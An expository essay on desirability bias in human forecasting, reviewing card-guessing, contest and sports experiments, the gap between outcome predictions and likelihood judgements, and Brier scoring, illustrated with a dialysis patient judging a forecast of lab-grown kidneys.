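# How Hoping for an Outcome Affects the Judgement of Forecasts

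## Hopes, forecasts and how a bias is detected

A woman on dialysis wants a kidney grown in a laboratory from her own cells. She reads a forecast that such kidneys will reach hospitals in ten years, and she has to decide how much to believe it. Nothing that happens this year or next will show whether she is right. A forecast is a claim about a future event, expressed as a yes or no, a date or a probability, and people often judge forecasts of events they want or dread. Since the 1930s psychologists have asked whether wanting an event makes people judge it more likely. They call this effect desirability bias, and its everyday name is wishful thinking.

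*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed experiments on whether hoping for an outcome makes people judge it more likely. The results were mixed and gave surprisingly little support for the effect, though most people assume it is real and common. Part of the problem is that people call several different things wishful thinking, and the most familiar evidence is about things other than this effect.

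### Hope and the neutral judge

Philosophers mostly begin from the standard account, in which to hope for something is to want it and to believe it possible but not certain. J. P. Day's version, which appears beside R. S. Downie's in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017), requires only that the person think the outcome has "some degree of probability, however small". The woman can therefore hope strongly for a laboratory kidney within ten years and still put the chance at 3%. If the evidence supports 3%, her hope has not affected her judgement. An optimist, by contrast, thinks the outcome more likely than not, or at least more likely than the evidence leads other people to think.

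Some philosophers have not separated hoping for an outcome from expecting it. Descartes included a disposition to think the outcome likely in his definition of hope, and Schopenhauer complained that hope makes what we wish for seem probable. If Descartes is right, hopeful people by definition lean towards expecting what they hope for. On the standard account, whether they do is a question for psychologists to investigate.

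Ariel Meirav objects to this account, arguing that hope must involve more than desire and belief, because two patients may want a kidney equally and both put their chance of getting one at 3%, yet one hopes and the other despairs. Andrew Chignell answers that the hopeful patient tends to focus on the outcome as possible, while the despairing patient tends to focus on it as improbable. If so, hope may pose some risk to judgement after all, because imagining how an outcome could happen can make it seem more likely. Krizan and Windschitl list this among the ways desire might raise expectations. Philip Pettit holds that hope in its fuller sense means acting as if the outcome had a good chance. A patient who keeps herself fit for surgery may be doing this while believing that her chance is poor, which is a reason not to infer people's forecasts from their behaviour.

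Krizan and Windschitl use a "dispassionate thinker" as a standard of comparison, meaning someone who is not swayed by a desire for a particular outcome. This person looks for evidence on both sides, weighs each piece by its importance and reliability, and turns the resulting sense of uncertainty into an answer, treating evidence for and against the outcome equally at every stage. In the kidney case, that means looking up the abandoned trials as well as the successful ones, asking the same questions about an encouraging animal study as about a discouraging one, and giving the same estimate one would give without a personal interest in the kidney. The estimate need not be cautious or close to 50%, because strong evidence can justify 95%.

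A neutral reader would also want to know what the forecast means. "Ten years" might be when the forecaster thinks arrival becomes more likely than not, or the earliest date they find plausible. "Reach hospitals" might mean one volunteer in a trial or a routine operation. A hopeful reader can choose the meanings that suit her hopes without thinking about a probability.

### Four things that pass for wishful thinking

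Suppose the evidence supports 30% and the woman says 50%. She is overoptimistic, meaning that she expects a good outcome more than the facts warrant. Her wish may be the cause, but such errors can also arise without one. She may have read only press releases. People underestimate their risk of a disease when nobody has told them what makes a person vulnerable to it, and roulette players expect their number to come up because they believe it is due. Some people use probability scales in a way that raises their estimates for any event, welcome or not.

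People who want an outcome are more likely than others to expect it, a pattern called the preference–expectation link. Hayes found it in the 1932 presidential election, when 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that Roosevelt would win and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted Hoover. Using election surveys from the 1950s to 1980, Granberg and Brent found correlations between preference and expectation of .42 to .68 across presidential races. Babad surveyed more than a thousand football fans before kick-off, and 93% expected their team to win. Nobody seriously disputes the link, and Krizan and Windschitl report it even among professional investment managers.

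Desirability bias is the narrower, causal claim that wanting an outcome raised a person's expectation of it without justification. People can be overoptimistic without this bias, and their hopes and forecasts can be linked without it.

Motivated reasoning is the broader category that includes desirability bias. It covers any reasoning influenced by the wish for a particular conclusion, including reasoning about the present, the past or oneself. Ditto and Lopez tested people for an enzyme deficiency that did not exist. Those who believed the deficiency was harmful took longer to accept that the test was complete, repeated it more often and rated it less accurate than those who thought it harmless. Krizan and Windschitl find the general evidence for motivated reasoning compelling, but they deny that it settles the question about forecasts.

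### Why the correlation proves little

Any of three other explanations could produce the preference–expectation link, and each applies to the woman with the forecast.

Her expectation may have shaped her wish. Voters sometimes shift towards the candidate they think will win, which political scientists call the bandwagon effect. People also talk themselves into liking what they believe is coming. A patient who had never heard of laboratory kidneys may begin to long for one only after a doctor tells her they are coming.

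Alternatively, the same information may have produced both the hope and the forecast. Someone who reads that a candidate is thoughtful has a reason to like the candidate and a reason to expect other voters to do the same. Krizan and Windschitl (2009) point out in *Wishful Thinking about the Future* that controlling for how much people know does not help much, because their hopes and forecasts depend on what they know. Two voters may have read the same number of articles, one about a thoughtful candidate and the other about an impetuous one. Correlational studies rarely measure such differences.

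The third explanation is that people can influence some of the outcomes they hope for. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, and training raises her chances, so she is right to be more confident than she would be if she did not care. The same goes for a surgeon who has devoted her career to laboratory kidneys and has a budget to spend on them, though her effort justifies extra confidence only to the extent that it makes success more likely. For this reason, researchers usually test for desirability bias with outcomes that participants cannot influence.

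Repeated surveys can help show whether preferences shape expectations or the reverse. In a panel study of the 2008 presidential election, Krizan, Miller and Johar found that over time preferences were more likely to shape expectations than the reverse, especially among people who identified strongly with their party. This makes the bandwagon effect a weaker explanation of the link between the two, at least in that election, but shared information could still explain it.

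To show that hoping for an outcome changes people's forecasts, a researcher has to control which outcome each person hopes for. Suppose Firm A and Firm B are bidding for a contract. Everyone in the study reads the same file on both firms, and a coin toss determines which readers will receive $1,000 if Firm A wins. None of them can affect the award. Because the money is assigned at random, the two groups differ only by chance in what they knew or felt beforehand. If the readers with money at stake then give Firm A a higher probability of winning, by more than chance would explain, the stake caused the difference.

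Even then, the stake may have affected estimates by drawing attention to an outcome rather than by making people want it. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar promised people money if a particular team won its next World Cup match, and people's estimates of that team's chances rose. Estimates rose about as much when the researchers offered no money and merely marked one team on the questionnaire, so the money may only have drawn attention to the team. One remedy is to vary how much people want the outcome, say by offering some readers $1 and others $50, while making the team stand out equally for everyone.

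This rigour limits what researchers can study. They cannot randomly assign people to have kidney failure, and a cash prize is a weak substitute for years of longing. Laboratory studies also tend to measure the forecast soon after they create the wish, whereas outside the laboratory desire has time to affect forecasts indirectly. Krizan and Windschitl give the example of political preferences that lead people to subscribe to certain newspapers, which then make them more optimistic about elections and wars. Shared information is therefore harder to separate from the effect of hope than it first appears. If the woman's hope influenced what she read and her reading raised her estimate, a researcher who controls for the reading will remove part of the effect under study.

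### When people know that someone will check

In her 1990 review of motivated reasoning, Kunda argued that people reach the conclusions they want only to the extent that they can build a reasonable case for them from the available information. Krizan and Windschitl add that people also let their wishes influence a judgement less when they believe somebody can or will find out whether it was true, a restraint they call verifiability constraints.

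Many classic demonstrations of motivated reasoning involve judgements that nobody will check. People decide that a test they failed was a poor test, or that research with bad implications for them is unconvincing, and nothing that happens later proves them wrong. By contrast, someone who predicts that the stock market will rise tomorrow will soon learn whether she was right. She wants to avoid looking foolish and being disappointed, and both motives lower her estimate of the chance of a rise. Some people also keep quiet about their optimism for fear of tempting fate.

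Fear of disappointment can reverse the bias. Psychologists call this bracing for loss, and *The Causes and Consequences of Drifting Expectations* treats it as a common response to waiting for uncertain news. People lower their expectations before the news arrives so that bad news will be less of a shock. In one study, students rated themselves more likely to test positive for a fictitious enzyme deficiency when researchers described it as severe rather than benign. A strong wish can therefore accompany a pessimistic forecast, and a researcher who looks only for excess optimism will miss this effect.

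The idea that people's forecasts are less wishful when they can be checked is plausible but still needs a good test. Gilovich, Kerr and Medvec found that as a task drew near, people became less overoptimistic about their own performance and thought more about what could go wrong. This fits the idea, but people partly control their performance, and their original overoptimism may have had nothing to do with desire. Experiments in which people predict card draws provide more direct evidence. If verifiability constraints were powerful, paying or urging people to be accurate should shrink the bias. It did not do so significantly, although only a few studies had tried.

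If the argument is right, the restraint it describes should be weakest for distant or vague forecasts. The dialysis patient will not find out for ten years whether the forecast was accurate, and if it is worded loosely enough, she may never find out. If she does find out, hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was, may alter her memory of what she expected. Armor and Taylor, whose work Krizan and Windschitl discuss, concluded that unrealistic optimism is most likely when outcomes are distant, ambiguous and controllable. The first two conditions hold for most long-range forecasts of technology.

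Her task also differs from a card player's in that she is judging someone else's forecast. She has to decide whether an argument convinces her, and the evidence of motivated reasoning is strong for this kind of judgement. She can call the forecast credible without giving a number that others could use to show she was wrong.

### Putting a number on the error

Checking a forecast properly requires a clear question, a stated probability and a scoring rule. "A hospital will transplant a laboratory-grown kidney into a patient by the end of 2036" is a clear enough question once someone has defined "laboratory-grown".

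Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give the example of a calibrated forecaster who states a 90% chance of snow on many days and sees snow on 90% of them. A single forecast cannot be calibrated or uncalibrated in this sense, because an event given a 30% chance either happens or does not. Forecasting skill also involves more than calibration. A forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of snow every day of the winter may be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide whether to drive on a particular day.

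The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1, according to *Brier score* in the scores software guide.

Return to the woman whose evidence supports 30% and whose hope raises her forecast to 50%. Assume that 30% really is the chance. If she states 30%, her score will be (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 should the event happen and (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 should it not. Weighting each score by its chance gives her expected score:

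0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21

If she states 50%, the score is 0.25 either way:

0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.25

Hope has worsened her expected score by 0.04, the square of the 0.20 by which it moved her forecast. In general, when the true chance is p and the stated probability is q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so nobody can avoid it. The second term is zero only when q equals p. Small distortions add very little to the score. If the true chance is 30%, stating 35% adds 0.0025, while stating 80% adds 0.25.

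Because the Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. If the score were the unsquared gap, someone who believed in a 30% chance would expect a score of 0.42 by saying so and a lower, better score of 0.30 by claiming that the event was impossible, which would encourage people to exaggerate.

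The score measures error, whatever the cause. A patient who said 50% because she had read a misleading article would lose the same 0.04 as one who said it because she hoped for a kidney, so a poor record can establish overoptimism but cannot by itself establish desirability bias. Luck can also hide overoptimism. If the kidney does arrive, the hopeful forecast scores 0.25 and the sober one 0.49, so the hopeful forecaster looks more accurate. Over ten independent questions of the same kind, she would still have the better score about 15% of the time. The average gap of 0.04 reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 such forecasts, all with known outcomes.

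## Experiments that make people want one outcome

Since 1951, psychologists have made people hope for an outcome by making a playing card worth points or money. Much of the firmest evidence for desirability bias comes from these card-guessing experiments. Guessing cards is very different from waiting for a kidney as a patient, and later studies have largely tried to move beyond card tasks.

### The marked card

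R. W. Marks ran what may have been the first of these experiments. As Krizan and Windschitl describe it, she prepared five pairs of card packs for children to draw from. Both packs in a pair had the same proportion of picture cards, which ranged from one in ten to nine in ten across the pairs. A child gained a point for drawing a picture from the winning pack and lost a point for drawing one from the losing pack. Marks told the children the proportions and, before each draw, asked whether they expected a picture, adding that she meant "what you really believe will happen".

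The two packs in each pair offered the same chance of drawing a picture, so a child with no stake in the draw would have had no reason to answer differently for them. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one from the winning pack, and none expected to draw one from the losing pack.

F. W. Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953. On average across the packs, 61% expected a marked card when it would win them points, and 48% when it would lose them points. That gap is far smaller than the one Marks found among children, and the later experiments with adults have all produced results closer to Irwin's than to Marks's.

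Julian Rotter objected in 1954 that participants had no reason to separate their expectations from their wishes. Someone who said "marked" when a marked card earned a point might have been expressing a hope rather than making a forecast. Later experimenters therefore urged participants to be accurate, or paid them for accuracy, and the effect mostly persisted. However, Crandall, Solomon and Kellaway found the effect only when exactly half the cards in a pack were marked.

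The pooled results suggest that the bias is largest in packs where half the cards are marked, but the differences between packs of different make-up were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced them. In a half-marked pack, "marked" is right as often as "unmarked", so a person who always predicts the card she wants will be right as often as anybody else. If the bias is largest there, much of the wishful thinking in these experiments does not reduce accuracy.

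Participants usually drew their own cards, so they may have been confident because they felt some control over the draw. Budescu and Bruderman tested this by having the experimenter draw for some participants. In two experiments it made no difference who drew.

### Naming an outcome and judging its chances

Marks and Irwin asked for outcome predictions, which name one outcome, such as "it will be a picture". An experimenter can instead ask for a likelihood judgement, a statement in numbers or words of how probable the outcome is. Krizan and Windschitl pooled the experiments in which researchers had controlled what people wanted, and found that which of the two people were asked for mattered more than any other factor they examined.

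Krizan and Windschitl measured the bias in outcome predictions with an odds ratio. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who do not. Among Irwin's students, the odds of predicting a winning card were 61 to 39, or about 1.56, and the odds of predicting a losing card were 48 to 52, or about 0.92. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean that desire made no difference. Across 12 samples totaling 841 adults playing games of chance, the average ratio was 2.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.89 to 2.71. At that ratio, if half of people predict an outcome when they do not want it, about 69% predict it when they do. The average excludes the children in Marks's study because their ratio of 15.9 was far higher than the rest.

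The measure used for likelihood judgements, g, is the gap between the average answers for wanted and unwanted outcomes, divided by the typical spread of people's answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Across nine samples in games of chance, with 286 people in total, g was 0.01. If answers typically vary by 15 percentage points around their average, that is a shift of less than a fifth of a percentage point. About half the samples leaned towards pessimism, so the average hides some disagreement. The clearest optimism appeared in a study by Biner and colleagues, in which students drew cards for a hamburger and the hungry ones were more confident of drawing the winning card.

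Card games don't show that desire leaves people's judgement of the odds unchanged. A participant who knows that five cards in ten are marked can answer "50%" by repeating what the experimenter told her, without making any judgement that her hopes could influence.

Contests and markets are better in this respect, because nobody tells participants the probability. Krizan and Windschitl found seven such experiments on likelihood judgements and could calculate an effect for five. Across those five, with 409 people in total, g was 0.20, a shift of 3 percentage points under the same assumption about spread. The true average may be lower, because the two experiments they had to leave out both found no significant effect.

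The results behind that average vary a good deal. Price divided people into arbitrary teams for a darts contest, and they rated a team's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher when it was their own. Klein promised people $15 if a particular contestant won a dot-estimating contest. The promise raised their estimates of the contestant's chances only if they had just learned that the contestant had won the first of the ten rounds, as though they needed some evidence to justify their optimism. Krizan and Windschitl themselves ran a trivia contest in which participants earned more if their teammate won. Participants were too optimistic about the teammate's chances in easy categories, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic in hard ones, such as baroque music, and the two errors cancelled out.

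### Sober odds and a hopeful guess

Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, proposed that "biased guessing" explains why people predict the card they want and yet give its chances correctly. On their account, people are mostly realistic about the odds. But a prediction has to name one outcome, and when nothing a person knows settles which one, her answer is partly a guess, and she leans towards the outcome she wants. She can know that only four cards in ten carry the mark and still predict the mark, since she will be right four times in ten.

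Another possible explanation is that desire biases how people evaluate the evidence, so that "four in ten" feels like more than it is. Or people might judge the four in ten accurately but have a lower threshold for predicting something pleasant. The experimenters may also have caused the effect themselves. In the older studies, the same person announced what a card was worth and asked aloud for the prediction, so a hopeful tone of voice might have influenced the answer.

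To keep the experimenter's tone of voice from influencing predictions, Windschitl and colleagues had 15 students work through 30 decks of ten cards on a computer screen that the experimenter could not see. Each card had one of two marks. For each deck, the screen showed whether drawing one of the marks would win the student $1, cost her $1 or do neither. The other mark was always worth nothing. Students earned 25 cents for correctly predicting which mark would be drawn, whatever the card was worth, and learned no results until the end. The table shows the share of predictions that named the mark that could win or lose $1, or the equivalent mark in decks without a stake.

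| Cards with that mark, out of ten | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing it wins $1 | 13% | 47% | 90% | 93% | 100% |
| Drawing it changes nothing | 0% | 3% | 60% | 90% | 97% |
| Drawing it costs $1 | 0% | 17% | 23% | 70% | 80% |

Each cell holds only 30 predictions, so small differences mean little, but some differences are large. When four cards in ten were marked, almost nobody predicted a mark with no money at stake, but nearly half did when they stood to win a dollar. Predicting the rarer mark cut their chance of earning the 25 cents from 60% to 40%, an average loss of 5 cents. In the evenly split decks, where the bias was largest, predicting the hoped-for outcome cost nothing.

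The results for the losing cards also show that the money did more than draw attention to an outcome, which was in doubt in the World Cup experiment. Students predicted a card that lost them a dollar less often than a card worth nothing. Attention alone would have made them predict it more often, because a card that loses a dollar is as conspicuous as one that wins a dollar.

To separate guessing from the other explanations, the researchers replaced the card draw with trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. A student might win $1 if the answer was the whale, whichever animal she named, and 25 cents for naming the right one. If desire distorts how people see evidence, it should have done so more here, because half-remembered facts are easier to distort than a count of cards. Students named an answer 58% of the time when they would win money if it was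 right and 52% of the time when they would lose money if it was right, a gap that chance could explain. The gap among students who predicted cards was 26 percentage points. The researchers had tested extra people on the trivia questions so that they would not miss an effect.

Biased guessing would explain this well. Someone with even a slight reason to think the answer is the lion would have to contradict herself to say "whale", so she doesn't guess. If this explanation is right, desire should affect answers again when people have no idea which is correct, and it did. On questions such as whether Andrew Jenkins or Edward Walker invented the lava lamp, students chose the profitable answer 48% of the time and the costly one 31%. This is weaker support than it looks, because the ordinary questions in the same experiment showed a gap of 9 points, and the researchers could not show statistically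 that the two gaps differed.

Another experiment with the cards changed only how students answered. Students who chose between two buttons named the winning mark 72% of the time and the losing mark 38%. Students who moved a slider between "definitely" one mark and "definitely" the other placed it, on average, at 53% for winning marks and 48% for losing ones, a difference of only borderline statistical significance.

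In the most direct test, 44 students gave two answers for every deck, a statistical assessment and then a hunch. When half the cards were marked, their assessments stayed at 50% whatever the stakes. Their hunches about drawing a marked card averaged 61% when it would win them $1, 51% when it was worth nothing and 53% when it would cost them $1. So the students could hold a statistical estimate and a more hopeful hunch at the same time, and report each when asked. Oddly, the chance of winning raised their hunches but the risk of losing didn't lower them, although predictions in the earlier card experiments had shifted in both directions.

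Students who scored high on a standard optimism questionnaire were not noticeably more biased than the rest. Students who were better with numbers showed somewhat less bias in their card predictions, but this may be a fluke, because the researchers tested many traits and found few links.

### Toy cars and robots

Once people know the proportions of cards in a shuffled deck, the only uncertainty left is chance, which theorists call aleatory uncertainty. The question about the whale and the lion involves epistemic uncertainty, because it is uncertain only to people who don't know the answer. Most important forecasts involve both kinds. For example, whether a company will make a profit next year depends on facts that an outsider could look up and on weather that nobody can foresee.

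In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues raced toy cars down a sloping board. They randomly assigned each of 53 students to a blue or a yellow team, and a win for the student's team earned points towards a snack. Before each race, the student could pick up and inspect both cars, but not push them, and then had to predict the winner. In a third of the pairs, the cars looked equally fast. In the others, one looked better because, for example, its rival was scratched or made of flimsy plastic.

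When the cars looked equal, yellow's supporters predicted a yellow win 75% of the time and blue's supporters 43%. When blue looked faster, the figures were 10% and 2%, and when yellow looked faster, 85% and 83%. The students therefore used the evidence, and their loyalties affected their predictions mainly when neither car looked faster.

So far these results are consistent with biased guessing. But the researchers also expected luck to encourage wishful predictions, just as the randomness of a card draw seems to let people name the rarer mark. Each pair of cars raced once on smooth tracks, where 4% of results were upsets, and once on a rough course of bumps and posts, where 18% were. The students recognised that the rough course involved more luck, yet their bias was not significantly larger there. In another experiment the researchers added obstacles until the slower car won a third of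 the unequal races, and again found no difference. They also hung a sign above the board, which read "Opportunity Parkway" for some students and "Hazard Parkway" for others, but the wording had no effect.

The next experiment used a different game, played online by 256 people. Each participant had one of two robots as her own. Each robot fetched a grid of 400 coloured squares, and the participant saw both grids for four seconds and predicted which held more squares of a given colour. If her robot lost, she had to find a spelling mistake before she could go on. In one version the whole grid counted, so anyone with enough time could have worked out the winner, yet the bias was still large. In the other version the computer picked one-eighth of each grid at random and counted only that part. Chance did increase the bias in this game, but modestly.

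Together, these experiments gave a bias of d = 1.11, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.48. Like g, d is the difference between averages divided by the spread of the answers. A value above 1 is very large for psychology, but each participant's score was an average over many predictions, which reduces noise, narrows the spread and so raises d. The bias here is therefore not necessarily much larger than the one in card games. The extra bias when the evidence was balanced was 0.35, and the extra bias from randomness was 0.12, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

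In the car races, the experimenters knew which team each student wanted to win, a weakness that the 2010 card experiments had removed. No experimenter supervised the people playing the robot game, so an experimenter's influence cannot explain those results.

These results fit poorly with the biased guessing explanation. People made hopeful predictions about cars on a smooth track and about grids whose squares they could in principle have counted, so the bias does not depend on luck or on questions as unanswerable as the one about the lava lamp. The results still fit the simpler claim that desire influences a prediction most when the evidence for each side is close. It is unclear why ordinary trivia questions would be an exception. Perhaps people hold an opinion about lions more firmly than an impression of 400 squares after four seconds.

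### One contest, two questions

The experiments with cars and robots revealed little about how likely people thought the outcomes were, because the researchers mostly asked for predictions. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues asked for both predictions and likelihood judgments about contests for which they gave participants no probabilities.

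In one basketball experiment, a coin toss assigned each of 269 students a team, red or white, and students got a candy bar if their team won. They watched about six minutes of a real 2010 women's college game. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when white had the ball and trailed by one point. Some students then said which team would win, and the others said which team was more likely to win. Both groups chose between the same two answers, and the questions are logically the same, since a person who thinks red is more likely to win ought to predict red.

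Among those asked who would win, 76% of the red team's supporters named red, compared with 26% of the white team's supporters. The bias nearly disappeared among those asked which team was more likely to win, with 71% of red's supporters and 69% of white's naming red.

This result conflicts with part of the earlier explanation. Windschitl and colleagues had suggested in 2010 that a slider keeps people from guessing because it offers a range of answers, but here the likelihood question had two buttons, just as the prediction question did. Park and colleagues argue instead that people understand the questions differently. They take "who will win?" as leaving some room for a hunch, and "who is more likely to win?" as asking for an assessment of the evidence. A survey of 101 people supported this, though the difference was modest. On a five-point scale from assessment to hunch, the prediction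 question scored 3.34 and the likelihood question 2.88. The basketball questions also differed slightly in wording, and the likelihood question had asked for the student's "best assessment". When the researchers added that phrase to the prediction question in a follow-up, 77% of students still predicted a win for their own team.

For the second contest, 314 students followed an obstacle race in still pictures. Hobie Call led throughout, with Cody Moat close behind. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of the two men. Students whose man won would get to rate animal memes or pictures of winning athletes, while the others would have to write about an experience of losing. The pictures stopped at the last obstacle, with Call still ahead.

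Call's supporters favoured him about 84% of the time, however the researchers worded the question. Among Moat's supporters, 82% named Moat when asked who would win, but only 44% said he was more likely to win, and 40% favoured him on a six-point scale of likelihood. One would expect the wording to matter more for Moat's supporters because he was behind. Call's supporters could be hopeful and realistic with the same answer, while Moat's had to choose between hope and realism.

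Among Moat's supporters, 44% thought he was the more likely winner, compared with only 15% of Call's supporters. Everyone had followed the same race, and chance alone had decided whom they supported. The likelihood judgements were therefore biased too, by 29 percentage points, though less than the predictions, which were biased by 65. This differs from the basketball result, which showed almost no bias in likelihood judgements. The students also gave numerical probabilities later in the session, and these too favoured the man they supported, so the effect was not limited to a choice between two buttons.

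This result is harder to dismiss than anything in the card games, where people could repeat a number, but it is not conclusive evidence that desire changed the forecasts. Giving a student an athlete makes her want him to win, but it also makes her pay more attention to him. The experiment had no equivalent of the card that costs a dollar, which would have been a competitor who stood out just as much but whom the student wanted to lose for reasons other than helping her own athlete. Students also gave numerical probabilities after their main forecast, so some may have chosen numbers to match it.

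In a final experiment, Park and colleagues assigned every student to support Moat and varied only the question. Among the 354 people whose answers they kept, 66% of those asked for a prediction said he would win, while 41% to 44% of those asked a likelihood question favoured him. Asking who was "likely to win" rather than "more likely to win" made no difference. The researchers had excluded about a quarter of the participants, mostly because they could not remember whom they were supporting or what had happened in the race.

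Experts outside the laboratory can also predict outcomes that they consider unlikely. Park and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Milkov of industry experts who forecast whether exploratory oil wells would succeed. Many predicted success for wells they had given less than a 30% chance. No experimenter had assigned these experts their hopes, so the study does not show that desire was responsible. But a forecaster who says "it will succeed" may not mean that success is more likely than failure. The dialysis patient might do well to ask her doctors how likely a laboratory kidney is within ten years, rather than whether she will get one.

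### Paying for accuracy and learning from results

Paying people for accuracy or urging them to be accurate barely reduced wishful predictions in the card experiments. Krizan and Windschitl compared five samples that received such payment or urging with seven that received neither. The odds ratios were 2.09 and 2.31 respectively, a difference that chance could easily explain.

This is limited evidence about whether paying for accuracy reduces the bias. The bias is largest in evenly split decks, where no prediction is better than any other, so a reward for accuracy gives nobody a reason to change a hopeful guess. Payment could improve predictions only where the evidence favours one side, and there the sums were trivial, 5 cents a guess in the example above. Larger payments would be a better test. Windschitl and colleagues cite Simmons and Massey (2012) to support their view that extra rewards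 do not change the size of the bias.

Paying for accuracy can also conceal a bias, because it lets people hedge. A student who stands to win a dollar if a certain mark comes up can predict the other mark, so that she gets 25 cents if she misses the dollar. Students in the 2010 experiments mostly predicted the mark that would win them the dollar. Krizan and Windschitl suspect that people dislike betting against themselves, perhaps from superstition, and are therefore wary of experiments that measure expectations by bets. In one of these, by Irwin and Snodgrass, 62% of participants staked more on the cards they wanted and 22.5% staked more on the ones they did not, but people whose hopes had no effect on their view of the odds could produce the same pattern if they preferred to bet on what they wanted.

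The evidence on paying for accuracy in likelihood judgements is thin but somewhat more encouraging. Pruitt and Hoge asked people for the probability that a light would flash next in a random sequence. People gave higher probabilities when a flash was worth money, with a g of 0.55. Among people who were also promised cash for accuracy, g was 0.35 and no longer significant. Bar-Hillel and Budescu asked for the chance that the Dow Jones index would move by 20 points or more in a week. They told participants which outcome to hope for and promised them a ticket for a $75 lottery if it happened. They also offered $20 to the most accurate forecaster. They found no bias, and some participants' comments suggested that the $20 was the reason. But in games of chance as a whole, likelihood judgements show almost no bias even without payment for accuracy, so there has been little bias for payment to reduce.

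Two experiments found a bias despite repeated feedback, which is evidence against the other candidate explanation, that people stop predicting what they want after a few disappointments. In the first toy-car experiment, students watched each of 24 races straight after predicting it, and the bias across the session was still large. People playing the robot game were also biased, although they saw the result of each of their 16 rounds and did the spelling task whenever they lost. These participants also knew that a result was coming within moments, when verifiability constraints, the restraint people show when someone will check, should be strongest.

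Only one car experiment in the main series, the one with the "Parkway" signs, withheld results until all the predictions were in, and it produced a smaller bias than the others. If seeing results reduced the bias, withholding them should have increased it. Windschitl and colleagues think the missing races may explain the drop, but they had also replaced some of the cars and added the signs, and they did not assign some students to see results and others not. If the missing races do explain it, the reason may be that watching one's own team race makes one care more about it.

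An afternoon with toy cars gives people little experience. Massey, Simmons and Armor studied American football fans over a season, which gave the fans far more results to learn from. But the fans already had loyalties to teams, which makes it harder to tell how much of their optimism came from wanting their team to win. Windschitl and colleagues class the study with the correlational work.

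## The same event judged before and after it happens

The basketball game in the experiment by Park and colleagues had finished long before any of the students saw it, yet most predicted a win for the team the coin toss had given them. This casts some doubt on the common assumption that people judge the past more neutrally than the future.

The assumption is hard to test because people usually know more about the past. In *The Prioritization of Prospection*, Caruso, Maglio and Van Boven (2025) treat the past's greater certainty as one of three basic differences between past and future. But an event can be over before people know its result. Suppose a laboratory has examined a biopsy from the woman on dialysis and nobody has phoned her yet. The result is fixed, but she can still hope, because hoping requires only that she wants an outcome and is not certain of it. Researchers can therefore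 test the effect of timing on judgement by comparing a future event with a past one whose result is hidden, and the effect of knowledge by comparing a hidden result with a known one.

### A die under a cup

In 1970 Rothbart and Snyder had people bet on the throw of a die. Some bet before the throw and others bet after it, while the die lay hidden. The chance of naming the right face was one in six either way, but people who bet before the throw staked more and felt more confident. *Uncertainty Revisited*, a law-review article on predictions and "postdictions" (guesses about past events), describes many experiments with the same pattern, in which the odds and payoffs were the same whether people bet before or after the event.

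In three studies by Brun and Teigen (1990), most people preferred to guess the throw of a die, the sex of a child or the winner of a match before the event rather than after it, regardless of the consequences of the guess or how long they had to wait for the answer. One possible reason is that people half believe a guess can influence a die that is still to be thrown. This may explain part of the preference, but it is a poor explanation when somebody else throws the die, and a worse one for the sex of a child. Most participants agreed that predictions are more exciting than guesses about the past.

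People may prefer a bet because it is more exciting, without thinking it more likely to win. They may also dislike guessing about the past because the answer already exists and a wrong guess looks like ignorance. Rothbart and Snyder's confidence ratings are closer to a judgement of probability. These ratings could reflect hope, since people want the number they bet on, but people who bet after the throw want their number just as much, so hope alone would not explain a difference in confidence between bets made before and after it.

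Young children seem to show the opposite pattern to adults. Robinson and colleagues found in 2006 that children were more willing to allow for several possible outcomes when the result was still undetermined than when it was settled but hidden. If children feel surer once the result is settled, the adult pattern does not simply follow from how uncertainty works.

Asking people for probabilities gives a less striking result than asking them to bet. In 1976, Fischhoff set the same events in the past for some people and in the future for others, without revealing how they turned out. This made little consistent difference to how likely people thought the outcomes were.

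Hanko and Gilovich (2008) did find a difference. According to *Prototypical prospection*, people in their research judged both winning and losing a coin toss more likely in the future than in the past. Hope cannot easily explain this, because wishful thinking about a future toss should have made winning seem more likely and losing less likely. *Prototypical prospection* links the finding to a tendency to see the future as relatively free of base rates (how often such things usually happen). A patient who thinks this way might neglect the record of past transplant programmes when she reads a new forecast, whether those programmes failed or succeeded.

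None of these experiments controlled which outcome people wanted while also varying the timing. An experimenter could easily do both with Marks's cards by telling some participants that a picture card wins a point and others that it loses one, and drawing the card face down either before or after they answer. If hope depends on the outcome being undecided, the bias should shrink when the card has already been drawn. The basketball result suggests that it would not shrink much, though the researchers asked who "will" win, and the students may have watched the recording as if it were live.

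### Stronger feelings about what lies ahead

People may also judge the past neutrally because they care less about it. In five experiments reported in *Looking forward, looking back* (2007), Van Boven and Ashworth compared anticipation with retrospection. People reported more intense emotions when they anticipated an event than when they looked back on it, whether it was pleasant or unpleasant. The events were Thanksgiving Day, annoying noises, menstruation and an imaginary all-expenses-paid ski holiday. In the Thanksgiving study, according to Florida Tech's *Planning Ahead or Looking Back?*, participants answered questions two weeks before the holiday and two weeks after it.

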